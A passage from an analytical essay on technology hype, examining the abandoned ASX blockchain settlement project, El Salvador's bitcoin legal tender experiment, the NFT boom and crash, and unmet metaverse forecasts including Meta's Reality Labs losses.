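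Accenture also questioned what the ledger was for. The computers on a blockchain follow a procedure for agreeing on the records because no single party has the authority to decide what they should say. ASX had that authority as the central operator. It kept the data correct, and its customers received a copy of the records as they stood at a given moment. Under the existing design, Accenture saw "little value" for those customers in running all the business rules on the ledger.

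ASX stopped work on the project on 17 November 2022, when the application was 63% complete. Its chairman, Damian Roche, conceded that the project, on its current course, would not be good enough for the exchange or its users, according to iTnews' *ASX axes blockchain-based core replacement*. The exchange wrote off A$245 million to A$255 million before tax. Computershare, which keeps share registers, had more than 60 people on the project for over five years and put its own costs at A$15 million to A$20 million. A third of the stockbrokers' association's members answered its survey on costs, and they reported spending A$69 million in total.

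Large software projects often fail whether or not they use a blockchain, and some of the problems Accenture found are common in such projects. ASX and Digital Asset disagreed about what was in scope and how far along the project was. Accenture also rated the ledger code as high quality, so it would be unfair to blame the technology for everything. But the slow round trips and the waiting came from the decision to distribute a system that already had a suitable central operator, and better management would only have exposed that problem sooner.

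The exchange's promises made it harder to change course. Accenture found that the wish to keep commitments to the market was driving design decisions. This is close to Van Lente's argument that promises turn into requirements. In the same February 2022 announcements, while the project was rated red, ASX still told investors that the new system would be "at the leading edge globally".

Three of that month's statements led the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), to sue the exchange in August 2024. In a June 2026 settlement, ASX (2026) admitted that "progressing well" had been misleading, and ASIC dropped its claims about the other two statements, which concerned whether the project was on schedule. On 3 July 2026 the Federal Court ordered ASX to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million and A$3 million in costs. The case concerned what ASX told the market,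 so the court did not decide whether choosing a distributed ledger was reasonable.

Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court grants ASX shareholder interim leave to sue former director* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the Federal Court gave Rosherville, an investment company and ASX shareholder, interim leave to sue five former directors and officers on ASX's behalf. Rosherville alleges that directors released funds for the project without properly informing themselves about it. The order only protects the claim from a six-year time limit, and the court has yet to decide whether the action can proceed. ASIC has also ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital, after three years of outages and settlement delays that The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026) links to the failed overhaul.

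For its second attempt, ASX bought a standard product from Tata Consultancy Services that was already running in Finland, South Africa and New Zealand (ASX, 2023). It uses a more traditional database, though ASX could add blockchain support later, according to iStart's *ASX BaNCS on TCS for Chess replacement*. The first part, which handles clearing (working out what each broker owes after a day's trading), went live on 20 April 2026. FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* (2026) puts the expected cost at about A$125 million. The second part, which will settle trades and keep the register, is due in 2029, eight years after the original launch date, so the conventional design has not yet done the whole job that the ledger failed to do.

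### Bitcoin as legal tender in El Salvador

The government of El Salvador used legal powers that no company has. On 7 September 2021 it made bitcoin legal tender alongside the US dollar, which the country had used since 2001, and required businesses to accept it. It also released Chivo, a digital wallet for bitcoin and dollars. Anyone who registered received $30 in bitcoin, and users got a discount on petrol. President Nayib Bukele said that bitcoin would make it cheaper for Salvadorans abroad to send money home and bring financial services to the majority of the population, who had no bank account.

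The best evidence on what happened comes from Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2023), in *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?*, published in *Science*. They commissioned a nationally representative, face-to-face survey of 1,800 households in early 2022 and compared it with transaction records from the blockchain. An online survey would have missed many of the people least likely to use the phone app being studied.

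Many Salvadorans downloaded Chivo in the first months, and then downloads almost stopped. NBER's *El Salvador’s Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*, a summary of the research, reports that more than 60% of the early downloaders had made no transaction since spending the bonus and that another 20% had not yet spent it. Fewer than one in five, then, kept using the wallet after spending the bonus. The most active users were mostly young, educated men with bank accounts, who were not the people the policy was meant to reach. Only about a fifth of businesses accepted bitcoin, although the law required all of them to, and most of those that received any changed it into dollars.

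The bonus failed to produce lasting use because it rewarded people once, for installing the wallet, and did nothing to encourage further payments. Shoppers who had spent the $30 could pay in dollars, as before, or buy more bitcoin to pay with. Bitcoin's price fell from about $50,000 in the week of the launch to below $17,000 at the end of 2022, so anyone who kept savings in bitcoin over that period lost about two thirds of their value. Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2022), in the working paper that preceded the *Science* article, also identified privacy concerns as a key barrier. Such concerns are understandable when the state runs the wallet, and in Chivo's first weeks hundreds of people complained that someone else had used their identity to claim the bonus.

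The mandate had a different weakness, because it obliged shops to accept bitcoin but depended on customers choosing to pay with it. Few did, so shopkeepers had little reason to learn the system, and customers who met a reluctant shopkeeper had another reason to use cash.

*An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) concludes that legal tender status cannot create the social acceptance that money needs, which fits the evidence well. The paper also treats El Salvador as proof that bitcoin is unsuitable as a national currency anywhere, a broad claim to base on one country. Salvadorans already had the dollar, so a harder test would be a country whose own money was collapsing, and no such country has tried it. The Central African Republic adopted bitcoin in April 2022 and removed the duty to accept it about a year later, but its currency was pegged to the euro and few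 of its people had internet access.

El Salvador also gave up the mandate. In December 2024 it reached an agreement with the International Monetary Fund on a $1.4 billion loan, and in January 2025 its legislature amended the bitcoin law to meet the loan's terms. Private businesses may now refuse bitcoin, taxes can be paid only in dollars, and the government agreed to withdraw from running Chivo. The government kept its own bitcoin and went on announcing purchases, treating it as something to hold, much as the young men in the survey probably did.

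### What did spread

Holding bitcoin has become common. In January 2024, American regulators approved funds that own bitcoin directly, which let anyone with a brokerage account invest, and by the end of 2025 those funds held more than $100 billion. Bitcoin's price reached about $126,000 in October 2025 and was near $88,000 at the start of 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's household survey, about 8% of American adults held or used cryptocurrency in 2024, nearly all of them as an investment. Anyone who predicted in 2016 that bitcoin would survive and make some people rich was right, but the prediction that people would buy groceries with it has not come true so far.

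People who pay with crypto-assets mostly use stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. About $300 billion worth were in circulation at the start of 2026, and two companies, Tether and Circle, had issued more than four fifths of them. Traders use most stablecoins to move in and out of other crypto-assets, and the large transfer totals that the industry publishes consist largely of such trading and of automated transfers. But people in countries such as Argentina, Turkey and Nigeria also buy stablecoins, without a government payment to encourage them, to save in dollars or pay suppliers abroad because their own currency is losing value or their banks ration foreign exchange.

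Stablecoins reintroduce the middleman that bitcoin was meant to remove, because the holder has to trust that the issuer has the dollars. That trust is not always justified. TerraUSD, which relied on an algorithm instead of reserves, collapsed in May 2022. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to back every coin with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, to publish their reserves each month and to be able to freeze coins when the law demands it. It also forbids them to pay interest to holders. In effect, the Act regulates dollar accounts with companies that keep their records on a blockchain. It takes effect by January 2027.

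Businesses outside finance bought very little blockchain technology. Lee Vinsel and Jeffrey Funk, in *Blinded by the Hype* (2022), put worldwide blockchain revenue at $1.9 billion in 2020. E-commerce had reached $446 billion by 2000, adjusted for inflation, less than ten years after the web opened to the public. The blockchain figure contradicts the claim that the technology was already transforming every industry, but small revenue doesn't reliably predict a technology's future. The same article, published five months before ChatGPT was released, put AI revenue at only $17 billion.

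### What founders and investors said

People in the industry had noticed much of this. Between May and December 2022, Winecoff and Lenhard interviewed 21 people who were building blockchain projects and 8 who were investing in them, most of them in North America. All worked on what promoters call web3, a proposed version of the web in which users hold their data and assets on blockchains and large platforms have less control. The timing favoured candour, because Bitcoin lost most of its value that year and TerraUSD, the lender Celsius and the exchange FTX all collapsed. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, industry events and referrals, so the interviews are evidence of how insiders reasoned but not of how common each opinion was.

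The interviewees hoped that users would control their own data and money and govern the platforms they used, and that people without access to banks or investments would gain it. Most of the founders were running young companies and found that user governance slowed them down, because a new product has to change quickly and a vote of all the token holders takes time. They therefore kept a central team and planned to hand over power later, but when the researchers asked how, few could give practical details. One interviewee said that claims of decentralisation usually meant "an invisible hierarchy", and another described a foundation that kept promising board elections but never held them.

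Money caused a second set of problems. Some founders called venture capitalists mercenaries, and one asked how a project could be collectively owned when a single investor had 20% of it. The investors replied that their contracts stopped them from selling tokens quickly and that they would lose future deals if they became known for betraying founders. Both sides complained about speculators, although, as Winecoff and Lenhard remark, the prospect of profit is one of the main reasons people adopt these technologies.

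Winecoff and Lenhard's interviewees talked a lot about fraud but largely disagreed about what counted as fraud. Several called Terra an obvious Ponzi scheme, while others, including some who had lost money in it, thought it was an honest design that failed. Many still wanted ordinary investors to protect themselves by doing their own research, which seems unlikely to work if professionals studying the same public records reached opposite conclusions. The researchers conclude that the interviewees did not believe existing web3 technology had achieved its ideals and generally could not say how it would.

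### The four questions for blockchain

Bitcoin has run since 2009, which shows that a blockchain can work, but not that one can be built for every purpose. ASX spent almost seven years on its ledger and never had one that met its requirements for speed and scale.

*Was it widely used?* As an investment and as a way to hold and move digital dollars, yes. It is also a niche technology in shipping, on stock exchanges and in shops, the places where its promoters said it would matter most. In each of the three trials someone already kept the records or issued the money, and the ledger did not offer users enough to make them change. Blockchain's value depends on there being nobody whom the users are willing to trust, and that is a less common situation than its promoters supposed. (NFTs, which had a boom and a collapse of their own, raise the question again for art and collectibles.)

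The form blockchain took was very much open to choice. TradeLens admitted only approved members, while Bitcoin admits anyone, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze a customer's money. People settled on these designs by bargaining, and Congress wrote part of the specification for American stablecoins.

Blockchain's design clearly did not guarantee the promised wide distribution of power. Mining ended up in pools, and most people who own bitcoin bought it through an exchange or a fund. The original design does seem to have one fixed effect: if no one has the authority to alter the ledger, no one can reverse a theft or restore a lost password. At an industry conference in 2023, panellists asked the audience who had lost assets by mismanaging their own keys, and nearly half raised their hands. Users can avoid that risk by giving their keys to a company, but then they have to trust a middleman again.

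## The rise and collapse of the NFT market

Unlike the blockchain projects in shipping, share trading and national currency, NFTs had no institution behind them that could press people to take part. Promoters sold them directly to the public, mostly as art and collectibles, and told buyers that everyone would soon own one.

### What the buyer of an NFT owns

In March 2021 the auction house Christie's sold an NFT of *Everydays: The First 5000 Days*, a collage by the digital artist Beeple, for $69.3 million. *NFTs for Art and Collectables* (Allen, Juels and colleagues, 2022) uses the sale to explain what an NFT is. The buyer controls a token, which is a short string of characters on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain lists the token beside an account number, and whoever has the account's private key, which works roughly like a password, can sell the token or give it away. An owner who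 loses the key also loses control of the token.

The string usually contains the address of an image file on another system, and anyone who follows it can view and copy the picture. In March 2021 an engineer, Jonty Wareing, followed the links in the *Everydays* token and found that they led to the image through a server belonging to MakersPlace, the start-up that handled the technical side of the sale. MakersPlace is now defunct, according to October Gallery's *Nifty Gateway has shut down, but NFTs are not dead* (2026). The image file can outlast the company because it is on a network where anyone can keep a copy, but the blockchain doesn't require anyone to do so.

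Most NFTs do not transfer copyright, and Beeple kept his, but Yuga Labs, which made the Bored Ape Yacht Club (10,000 cartoon apes), let owners use their own ape commercially. The actor Seth Green was developing a series around his ape when a thief tricked him out of it in May 2022 and resold it. Maddox and Smith (2025) recount in *Hope, hustle, and hype* that the licence did not mention theft, so nobody was sure whether Green could still use the character. Work on the series stopped until he bought the ape back, at a reported premium of $100,000.

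Many buyers probably did not know any of this. After a joint study with the patent office, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) acknowledged concerns that buyers and sellers did not know what rights were involved. It advised against changing the law and favoured public education and clearer product information.

### The boom

The first popular NFTs were CryptoKitties, cartoon cats that players could breed and sell. CryptoKitties clogged the Ethereum network in December 2017, but interest then faded. *Mapping the NFT revolution* (Nadini, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) studied 6.1 million trades between June 2017 and April 2021 and found that people traded only about $60,000 of NFTs a day until mid-2020, but more than $10 million a day by March 2021.

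Most NFTs were cheap even then, and the prices that made the news came from a small part of the market. Three quarters of NFTs had an average price below $15, and only 1% averaged more than $1,594. From July 2020, art accounted for about 71% of the money spent but only 10% of the transactions. The most active tenth of traders took part in 85% of all transactions. Only about a fifth of the NFTs were ever resold.

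Monthly NFT trading volume passed $3.5 billion in September 2021. Maddox and Smith cite a peak of $12.6 billion in January 2022, followed by a fall to just over $1 billion in June. The January figure is doubtful, though, because of wash trading, in which people sell to themselves or to an accomplice to fake demand. This is easy with NFTs because one person can open any number of accounts without giving a name.

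von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *NFT Wash Trading*, looked for it in the 52 largest Ethereum collections up to November 2021. They drew each NFT's history as a chain of accounts and flagged chains that returned to an earlier owner, as well as very quick resales at almost the same price. This picked out 2.04% of sales, worth $149.5 million. They call the result a lower bound, because a careful cheat would avoid both patterns, but they also concluded that wash trading might be less common than industry observers had estimated.

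Two months after their data ended, a new marketplace called LooksRare began paying traders in its own tokens according to how much they traded. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) finds that wash trading peaked on 11 January 2022, the day after the launch. In one sale of a Bored Ape for 91 ether (Ethereum's currency), the buyer and the seller each received about $3,500 in tokens. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) identifies $3.4 billion of wash trading on Ethereum and attributes 97% of it to LooksRare. Most of these traders probably wanted the tokens and had little interest in faking demand, but their trades still inflated the trading totals that other people took as a sign of demand.

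*Beyond the Surface* (2023) cites an industry estimate that wash trades made up as much as 80% of NFT volume at the January peak. If January's $12.6 billion included that share, genuine sales were about $2.5 billion, and the fall to $1 billion by June was still a collapse, but of about 60% instead of 92%.

### What is left of the market

Trading never recovered. Traders Union's *NFT marketplace Nifty Gateway to close amid prolonged market decline* (2026) puts total volume at about $5.5 billion in 2025, down from more than $50 billion at the 2022 peak. Weekly sales were $42.1 million at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Weekly NFT Sales Reach $42.13 Million; Ethereum Ranks First* (2026), and $35.1 million in mid-November. At that rate, annual sales would be about $2 billion. Data companies count differently, so only the very large changes are reliable.

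Most NFT marketplaces have closed or moved into other business. Kraken, LG and X2Y2 shut theirs or announced closures in 2025, and OpenSea, once the market leader, turned to trading cryptocurrencies that October. Nifty Gateway, which had reported $300 million of sales in 2021, closed in February 2026. Hyperallergic's *Another NFT Platform Bites the Dust* (2026) reports that, according to one user, the company had suggested taking screenshots of the NFTs. Magic Eden dropped its Bitcoin and Ethereum markets in March to concentrate on another blockchain, Solana, and on a crypto casino (Miller, 2026, *Magic Eden Initiates Major Changes in Marketplace Strategy*). In October Blur announced that it would close its website the following month. *Blur’s Frontend Shutdown Tests NFT Protocol Resilience* (Thompson, 2026) notes that the marketplace would stay active on the blockchain without the website.

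Some uses of NFTs have lasted. The Museum of Modern Art in New York holds CryptoPunks, an early set of computer-generated faces. The best-selling collection in mid-November 2026 was Courtyard, according to EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026). Courtyard's tokens represent physical trading cards stored in a vault, and a token's owner can request the card.

### The claim that 95% of NFTs are worthless

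The best-known statistic about the collapse comes from dappGambl, a website that reviews crypto casinos. In September 2023 it reported that 69,795 of the 73,257 NFT collections it examined, or 95%, had a market value of zero ether. It then said that 95% of NFT holders, more than 23 million people, had worthless investments. Rolling Stone, The Guardian and many other outlets repeated the 95% figure, and Hyperallergic was still using it in January 2026.

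White (2023), in *News flash*, shows why the 95% figure is weak evidence of a crash. Anyone can create a collection, and most people who do never sell much, so dappGambl needed a comparable figure from the boom and did not provide one. dappGambl also treated a share of collections as a share of people. An unsold set of drawings counts as much as the Bored Apes in the 95%, although its creator may be its only owner. ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reports that only 21% of the collections in the study had sold out.

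White, a prominent critic of crypto, agrees that the market had become "a ghost town". In 2024, the website NFT Evening gave a similar figure, calling 96% of collections "dead" because they had no trades, few sales and little activity on social media. The fall in trading volume is much better evidence of a collapse than either percentage, because it compares the same market at two dates.

### Why people bought, and why they stopped

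Maddox and Smith describe the history of art NFTs in three stages, which they call hope, hustle and hype, and death and taxes. The hope was that digital artists could at last earn a living and that people shut out of the usual ways of building wealth could find another, which appealed strongly during the pandemic. Celebrities then lent NFTs credibility. Finally, thefts, frauds, ridicule, environmental objections and legal action led NFTs to lose what Maddox and Smith call their social licence to operate, a term from the mining industry for public acceptance of a business.

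A simpler explanation is that prices depended on new buyers. Most NFTs pay no income, so an owner can profit only by finding someone who will pay more. Suppose Ann buys a token from an artist for $100 and sells it to Ben for $300, and Ben sells it to Cara for $900. Ann has gained $200 and Ben $600, while Cara has spent $900. Together they are down the $100 that went to the artist, and Cara's token is worth whatever a fourth buyer will pay. Jack Dorsey's first tweet sold as an NFT for $2.9 million in March 2021. A year later its owner asked for $48 million, and the best early offer was about $280.

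The timing favours the simpler explanation. Sales had already collapsed by June 2022, before most of the lawsuits and regulators' actions. Ether also lost about 70% of its dollar value in the first half of that year, which made crypto investors poorer and reduced the dollar value of any sale priced in ether. NFT buyers did not come back after Ethereum reduced its environmental impact in September 2022, when a new method of agreeing on blocks cut its electricity use by more than 99%. Nadini and colleagues had seen the reverse effect during the boom. The share of resales made at a loss fell from two thirds in 2017 to 27% in 2021, and they attributed the higher prices of CryptoKitties to a growing number of potential customers.

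But the simpler account does not explain why so many new buyers arrived in 2021, or why they stayed away later. Bitcoin reached a record price in October 2025, in a year when NFT trading was about a tenth of its peak. A loss of public acceptance would help explain that difference. Maddox and Smith also agree with part of the simpler account, since they say that public acceptance itself depended on prices that kept rising. Their evidence consists of prominent cases and public discussion, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. The need for new buyers probably explains the crash, and the damage to NFTs' reputation helps explain why no second boom followed.

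### The warning about being left behind

Many people who predicted that everyone would use NFTs had a financial interest in them. Paris Hilton praised NFTs as an investment. She had invested in at least one NFT platform and sold more than $1 million worth of her own NFTs. In January 2022 the actor Reese Witherspoon predicted that everyone would soon have a parallel digital identity, and asked her followers if they were planning for it. The next month her production company announced a partnership with the NFT collection World of Women. *32 NFT predictions that aged like milk* (Tomlin, 2026) collects many more examples. The founder of Star Atlas, a game with NFT spaceships, said it "could bring in billions of users", but one of its games had about 2,000 monthly users when the company stopped counting.

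Independent forecasters could be just as wrong. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies predicted in January 2022 that NFTs would be worth more than $80 billion by 2025, but Tomlin puts their value in August 2026 at around $1.7 billion.

Maddox and Smith argue that the promotion made people feel they had to "jump now" to protect themselves against an uncertain future. Such a warning can raise prices for a while, because a popular collection has a fixed number of tokens and frightened buyers bid up the price. The next buyers then take the rise as proof that the warning was right. The process ends when too few people are left to persuade.

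Some predictions come true because people believe them, but this one was unlikely to. Each carrier that joined TradeLens made it more useful, whereas each new owner of a Bored Ape raised the price of the other apes without making them more useful. The parties and online groups for owners were a partial exception, but a club with 10,000 memberships could never have become something everyone needed to join.

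### Lawsuits and regulators

Prosecutors pursued sellers who took the money and disappeared. The creators of Frosties, a set of 8,888 cartoon ice creams, closed their communication channels in January 2022 and moved about $1.1 million to other accounts. Federal prosecutors in New York charged two men that March. The developer of Mutant Ape Planet later pleaded guilty over a similar $2.9 million scheme.

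Cases about promotion were harder to win. In December 2022 buyers sued Yuga Labs, alleging that it had secretly paid celebrities to promote its Bored Ape NFTs. They later added Sotheby's as a defendant, accusing it of overstating mainstream interest in the apes. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2025 because the buyers had not shown that the NFTs were securities, the legal category for investments such as shares.

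The US Securities and Exchange Commission had more success through settlements. In September 2023 the company behind *Stoner Cats*, an animated series with Mila Kunis, agreed to pay $1 million for selling about $8 million of NFTs without registering them as securities. Two of the five commissioners dissented and compared the tokens to *Star Wars* collectibles. The agency became less interested in such cases after its leadership changed, and closed an investigation of OpenSea in February 2025. These cases concerned theft, hidden payments and missing paperwork, so they posed little legal risk to promoters who sincerely but wrongly said that NFTs were the future.

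### Did the public stop believing in inevitability?

Some critics of the technology industry believe that the collapse made people readier to doubt that AI was inevitable, because they had heard the same claim about NFTs and then watched them fail. This is plausible, but the support for it is mostly commentary.

The available surveys are a poor fit for the idea that the NFT collapse made people doubt claims that a technology is inevitable. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, so it hardly changed while the NFT market was collapsing. It reached 52% in August 2023, but a more obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks before the December survey and which had become widely known by August. Pew's question is also an imperfect test,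 because some people worry about AI because they think nobody can stop it. No survey seems to have tested the idea directly by asking people before and after 2022 whether they believed claims of inevitability.

Investors were still drawn to large promises. Maddox and Smith observe that the venture capital and talent behind NFTs had already shifted towards generative AI.

### NFTs and the four questions

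Developers had working NFTs years before the boom, but NFTs have not come into wide use. CryptoSlam, a data company, counted about 86,000 buyers worldwide in a week of November 2026. That is a respectable number for a collectors' market, but tiny for a technology that everyone was supposed to need.

People could choose almost everything about how an NFT worked. Creators decided whether to include copyright and whether to store a small image on the blockchain itself. Marketplaces decided whether artists would receive royalties on resales. Allen and colleagues had described automatic royalties as a boon for artists, but the payments depended on marketplaces agreeing to collect them. Blur attracted traders by letting them pay very little in royalties, and in 2023 OpenSea announced that it would make royalties optional too.

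NFTs had no fixed effect on artists. Tyler Hobbs sold works from his Fidenza series as NFTs, and one that first sold for $1,400 later resold for $3.3 million. Other artists found strangers selling copies of their pictures as NFTs without permission.

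## Virtual reality and the metaverse

Promoters of NFTs often said that people would use them to own things in the metaverse, a promised network of lasting, shared virtual worlds entered through headsets or screens. The metaverse was a new name for an older promise. Since the early 1990s, technologists have said that people will soon work, shop and meet friends in simulated places. Forecasters gave dates and numbers for several versions of this promise, and some of those dates have passed.

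### From arcade headsets to smart glasses

Virtual reality (VR) surrounds the user with a simulated scene, usually through a headset that changes the picture as the head turns. Many people first tried it in the early 1990s on arcade machines made by the British company Virtuality. The pictures were crude and lagged behind the player's head movements, which made some people feel sick. Nintendo tried to bring VR into homes in 1995 with the Virtual Boy, a tabletop viewer that displayed games in red and black. Nintendo sold fewer than 800,000 of them and dropped the product within a year.

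The next version of virtual reality did not need headsets. Second Life, which the American company Linden Lab opened in 2003, is a three-dimensional world on an ordinary computer screen. People move around it as digital figures called avatars, and make and sell digital goods. Enthusiasts were already using the word "metaverse", which the novelist Neal Stephenson had coined in *Snow Crash* (1992). A 2007 conference at MIT had a headline session on Second Life, Google Earth and "the Future of the Metaverse", according to Elon University.

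Interest in VR headsets revived with the Oculus Rift, which raised $2.4 million through crowdfunding in 2012. Facebook bought Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014, saying VR could become the next social and communications platform. It renamed itself Meta in October 2021. When Apple released its $3,499 Vision Pro headset in February 2024, it called the device a spatial computer and avoided the terms "virtual reality" and "metaverse". Since then, Meta has put more of its effort into smart glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, speakers and an AI assistant.

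Wählisch (2026), in *The Metaverse is Dead. Long Live the Hype*, recounts much of this history and points out that the names do not all describe the same technology. Augmented reality (AR) adds digital information to the user's view of their real surroundings. Extended reality (XR) is a general term for AR, VR and similar technologies, which the metaverse was supposed to combine.

### Forecasts that have come due

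In 2007 Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users and Fortune 500 companies would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011. iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011* reported the forecast and Gartner's view that companies should not ignore virtual worlds but should mostly limit their spending until the worlds matured. Downes (2007), in *80% with a Second Life*, called the prediction ridiculous. He thought there was an outside chance that so many people would try a virtual world once, but "no chance" that they would become active participants.

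Downes was right about active use, which fell far short of Gartner's forecast even on a generous count. A little over 2 billion people were online at the end of 2011, so the forecast required more than 1.6 billion of them to have a presence in a virtual world. Second Life had about a million active users in 2008. Children's worlds and online games had tens of millions more, but most people who registered for a virtual world soon stopped using it.

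Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of the world's people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, and that 30% of organisations would have products and services ready for it. It said the metaverse would "impact every business that consumers interact with every day". The next month, the World Economic Forum's *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* (2022) repeated the prediction for a wider audience.

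A quarter of the world's population is about 2 billion people. Gartner defined a metaverse as a persistent, shared virtual space that people could enter from any device, including a tablet. It expected activities in separate digital worlds to move eventually into a single environment. No such environment exists, so by that definition almost nobody spends an hour a day in a metaverse.

A looser reading of Gartner's forecast would include games in which people meet as avatars. Roblox, one of the largest, averaged about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, and they spent an average of nearly three hours a day on it. Its daily users were only about 7% of the number the forecast required. Adding Minecraft and Fortnite would raise the total by less than their user numbers suggest, because many people play all three. Gartner had again advised caution, warning companies against investing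 heavily in any one metaverse, so a client who followed its advice would have lost little.

According to Talking Points Memo's *Remember the Metaverse?*, the consultancy McKinsey predicted in June 2022 that the metaverse could be worth $5 trillion by 2030. The Nation cites a figure of $13 trillion, the top of the bank Citi's range for 2030.

These forecasts are not due yet, and it may be hard to tell whether they came true. Fast Company argues that enthusiasts relabelled much of the existing digital economy, including gaming, online shopping and advertising, as the metaverse, which allowed their forecasts "to assume an air of inevitability". Online shopping, which was going to grow anyway, made up about half of McKinsey's total. A forecaster with a broad enough definition could therefore claim success in 2030 even if hardly anyone used a headset.

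Business opinion of the metaverse has cooled. In a poll by the research company GlobalData in the third quarter of 2025, 59% of respondents said that the metaverse was all hype and no substance, according to Verdict.

### What Meta spent, and who came

When Facebook became Meta, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. In 2017 he had set a similar goal of getting a billion people into VR. He also had a business reason for wanting a new platform, because Apple and Google control the software on phones and so set many of the rules for Facebook's apps. Pixel Envy's *The Metaverse Fever Dream* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that one of his great regrets was that "we didn't get to shape the way that mobile platforms developed".

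Reality Labs, Meta's VR and AR division, has cost the company far more than it has earned. The figures below for 2022 and 2023 come from ForkLog, those for 2024 and 2025 from Meta (2026), and those for 2026 from Sims's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) and Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
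| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $1.3 billion | $12.7 billion |

Revenue at Meta's Reality Labs division was only about 2% higher in 2025 than in 2022, while its annual loss grew by $5.5 billion. In 2025 the division spent almost $10 for every dollar it took in. Its losses since late 2020 add up to about $92 billion, which includes spending on smart glasses as well as the metaverse.

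Meta could afford such losses because its apps, including Facebook and Instagram, made an operating profit of $102 billion in 2025. Few promoters have had so much money to make a prediction come true, so lack of funds is a poor explanation for what happened. Even with the money to pay engineers and sell headsets cheaply, Meta could not make people want to spend their evenings in Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world.

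Horizon Worlds opened to adults in the United States and Canada in December 2021. Meta initially aimed for 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022, but internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal that October showed fewer than 200,000. Cripps reports in *Meta Reverses Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown Days After Announcing It* that the number never exceeded a few hundred thousand, and contrasts this with Zuckerberg's figure of a billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since his figure was for the whole metaverse and his decade does not end until 2031. Reaching a billion by then would still take extraordinary growth.

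Meta doesn't regularly publish unit sales for its Quest headsets. Company figures leaked in early 2023 put the total at nearly 20 million, which is good for a games console but too low for a successor to the phone. Sales have weakened since. Output Lag reports that Reality Labs' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 6% lower than a year earlier, because a drop in Quest sales outweighed growth in glasses revenue.

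Meta laid off staff at its VR studios in April 2025 and made much larger cuts the following year. Ahmad (2026), in *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash*, reports that by March 2026 it had cut more than 1,500 jobs in Reality Labs. On 17 March it told users that Horizon Worlds would leave Quest headsets in June and continue on phones and the web. Fans said they were heartbroken, and the next day Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, promised to keep the VR version running. He insisted that VR was not dead and, according to The Shortcut's *Meta says it isn’t shutting down Horizon Worlds VR after all*, called the metaverse "misunderstood".

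The reprieve was limited. Sutrich explains in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR* that since 15 June 2026 users have been able to visit existing VR worlds but not build or update them. Bosworth said there was a much bigger audience on phones, where people had downloaded the app 45 million times. Downloads are a weak measure of use, as the Chivo wallet showed in El Salvador. Meta's virtual world now depends on other companies' phones, although Meta bought Oculus partly to avoid relying on them.

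### Governments plan for virtual worlds

South Korea adopted a metaverse strategy across its ministries in January 2022, with plans for platforms, training, companies and ethical principles. It aimed to have the world's fifth-largest metaverse market by 2026. Universities built virtual campuses, and *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* (Hong, 2026) recounts how a South Korean journalist later wandered alone through abandoned ones. Many of the campuses had seven-figure development costs but only hundreds of daily users. If the costs are in dollars, each of these campuses cost at least $1,000 per daily user. The city of Seoul offered public services in its own virtual world, but closed it in October 2024, less than two years after opening it to the public.

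In late 2022 China's government said that by 2026 the country should sell more than 25 million VR devices and have an industry worth more than 350 billion yuan, or about $52 billion at the exchange rate of October 2026. The year is not over, but the sales target looks out of reach. The research company IDC estimated shipments of AR and VR headsets in China at about 725,000 in 2023, 40% fewer than the year before. At that rate it would take more than 30 years to sell 25 million. The industry's value is harder to assess, because officials can decide which software and services to include.

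The European Commission called its July 2023 strategy "a head start in the next technological transition". That phrase implies that the transition is coming and that Europeans can decide only how early to prepare for it.

XRA, the trade association for the American XR industry, uses other governments' plans to argue that the United States should lead in the technology. Its *Reality Check Executive Summary* (2024) cites Chinese plans for a "commanding role" and more than $10 billion of European funding for critical technologies. That funding covers many technologies besides VR, so the figure doesn't show how much Europe is spending on headsets.

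In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 53 policies on immersive technologies in 23 countries and the European Union. Governments had introduced 70% of them since 2020. Most aimed to speed up development and adoption, while few dealt directly with risks such as headsets collecting data about users' bodies and emotional reactions. Collingridge would have found this a wasted opportunity, because rules about such data are easiest to make before an industry depends on them.

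Expectations probably influenced the rise in policymaking more than use did. Headset sales were falling in China soon after its government set its targets, and South Korea published its strategy within three months of Facebook's change of name. The OECD thinks the rise was probably due to growing adoption and the technologies' effects on society, which may be part of the explanation. The public cost is unknown because the OECD counted policies rather than spending, and many of the policies support VR through broader digital programmes.

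### What people do use

Second Life is still running. On its twentieth anniversary in 2023, its operator reported roughly 750,000 monthly users and a working economy in which people make and sell digital goods. That is not far below the number of active users in 2008, so most users have either stayed or been replaced, long after journalists lost interest. Wählisch concludes that Gartner was wrong about the scale of virtual worlds but that such worlds can support a real community, which seems fair.

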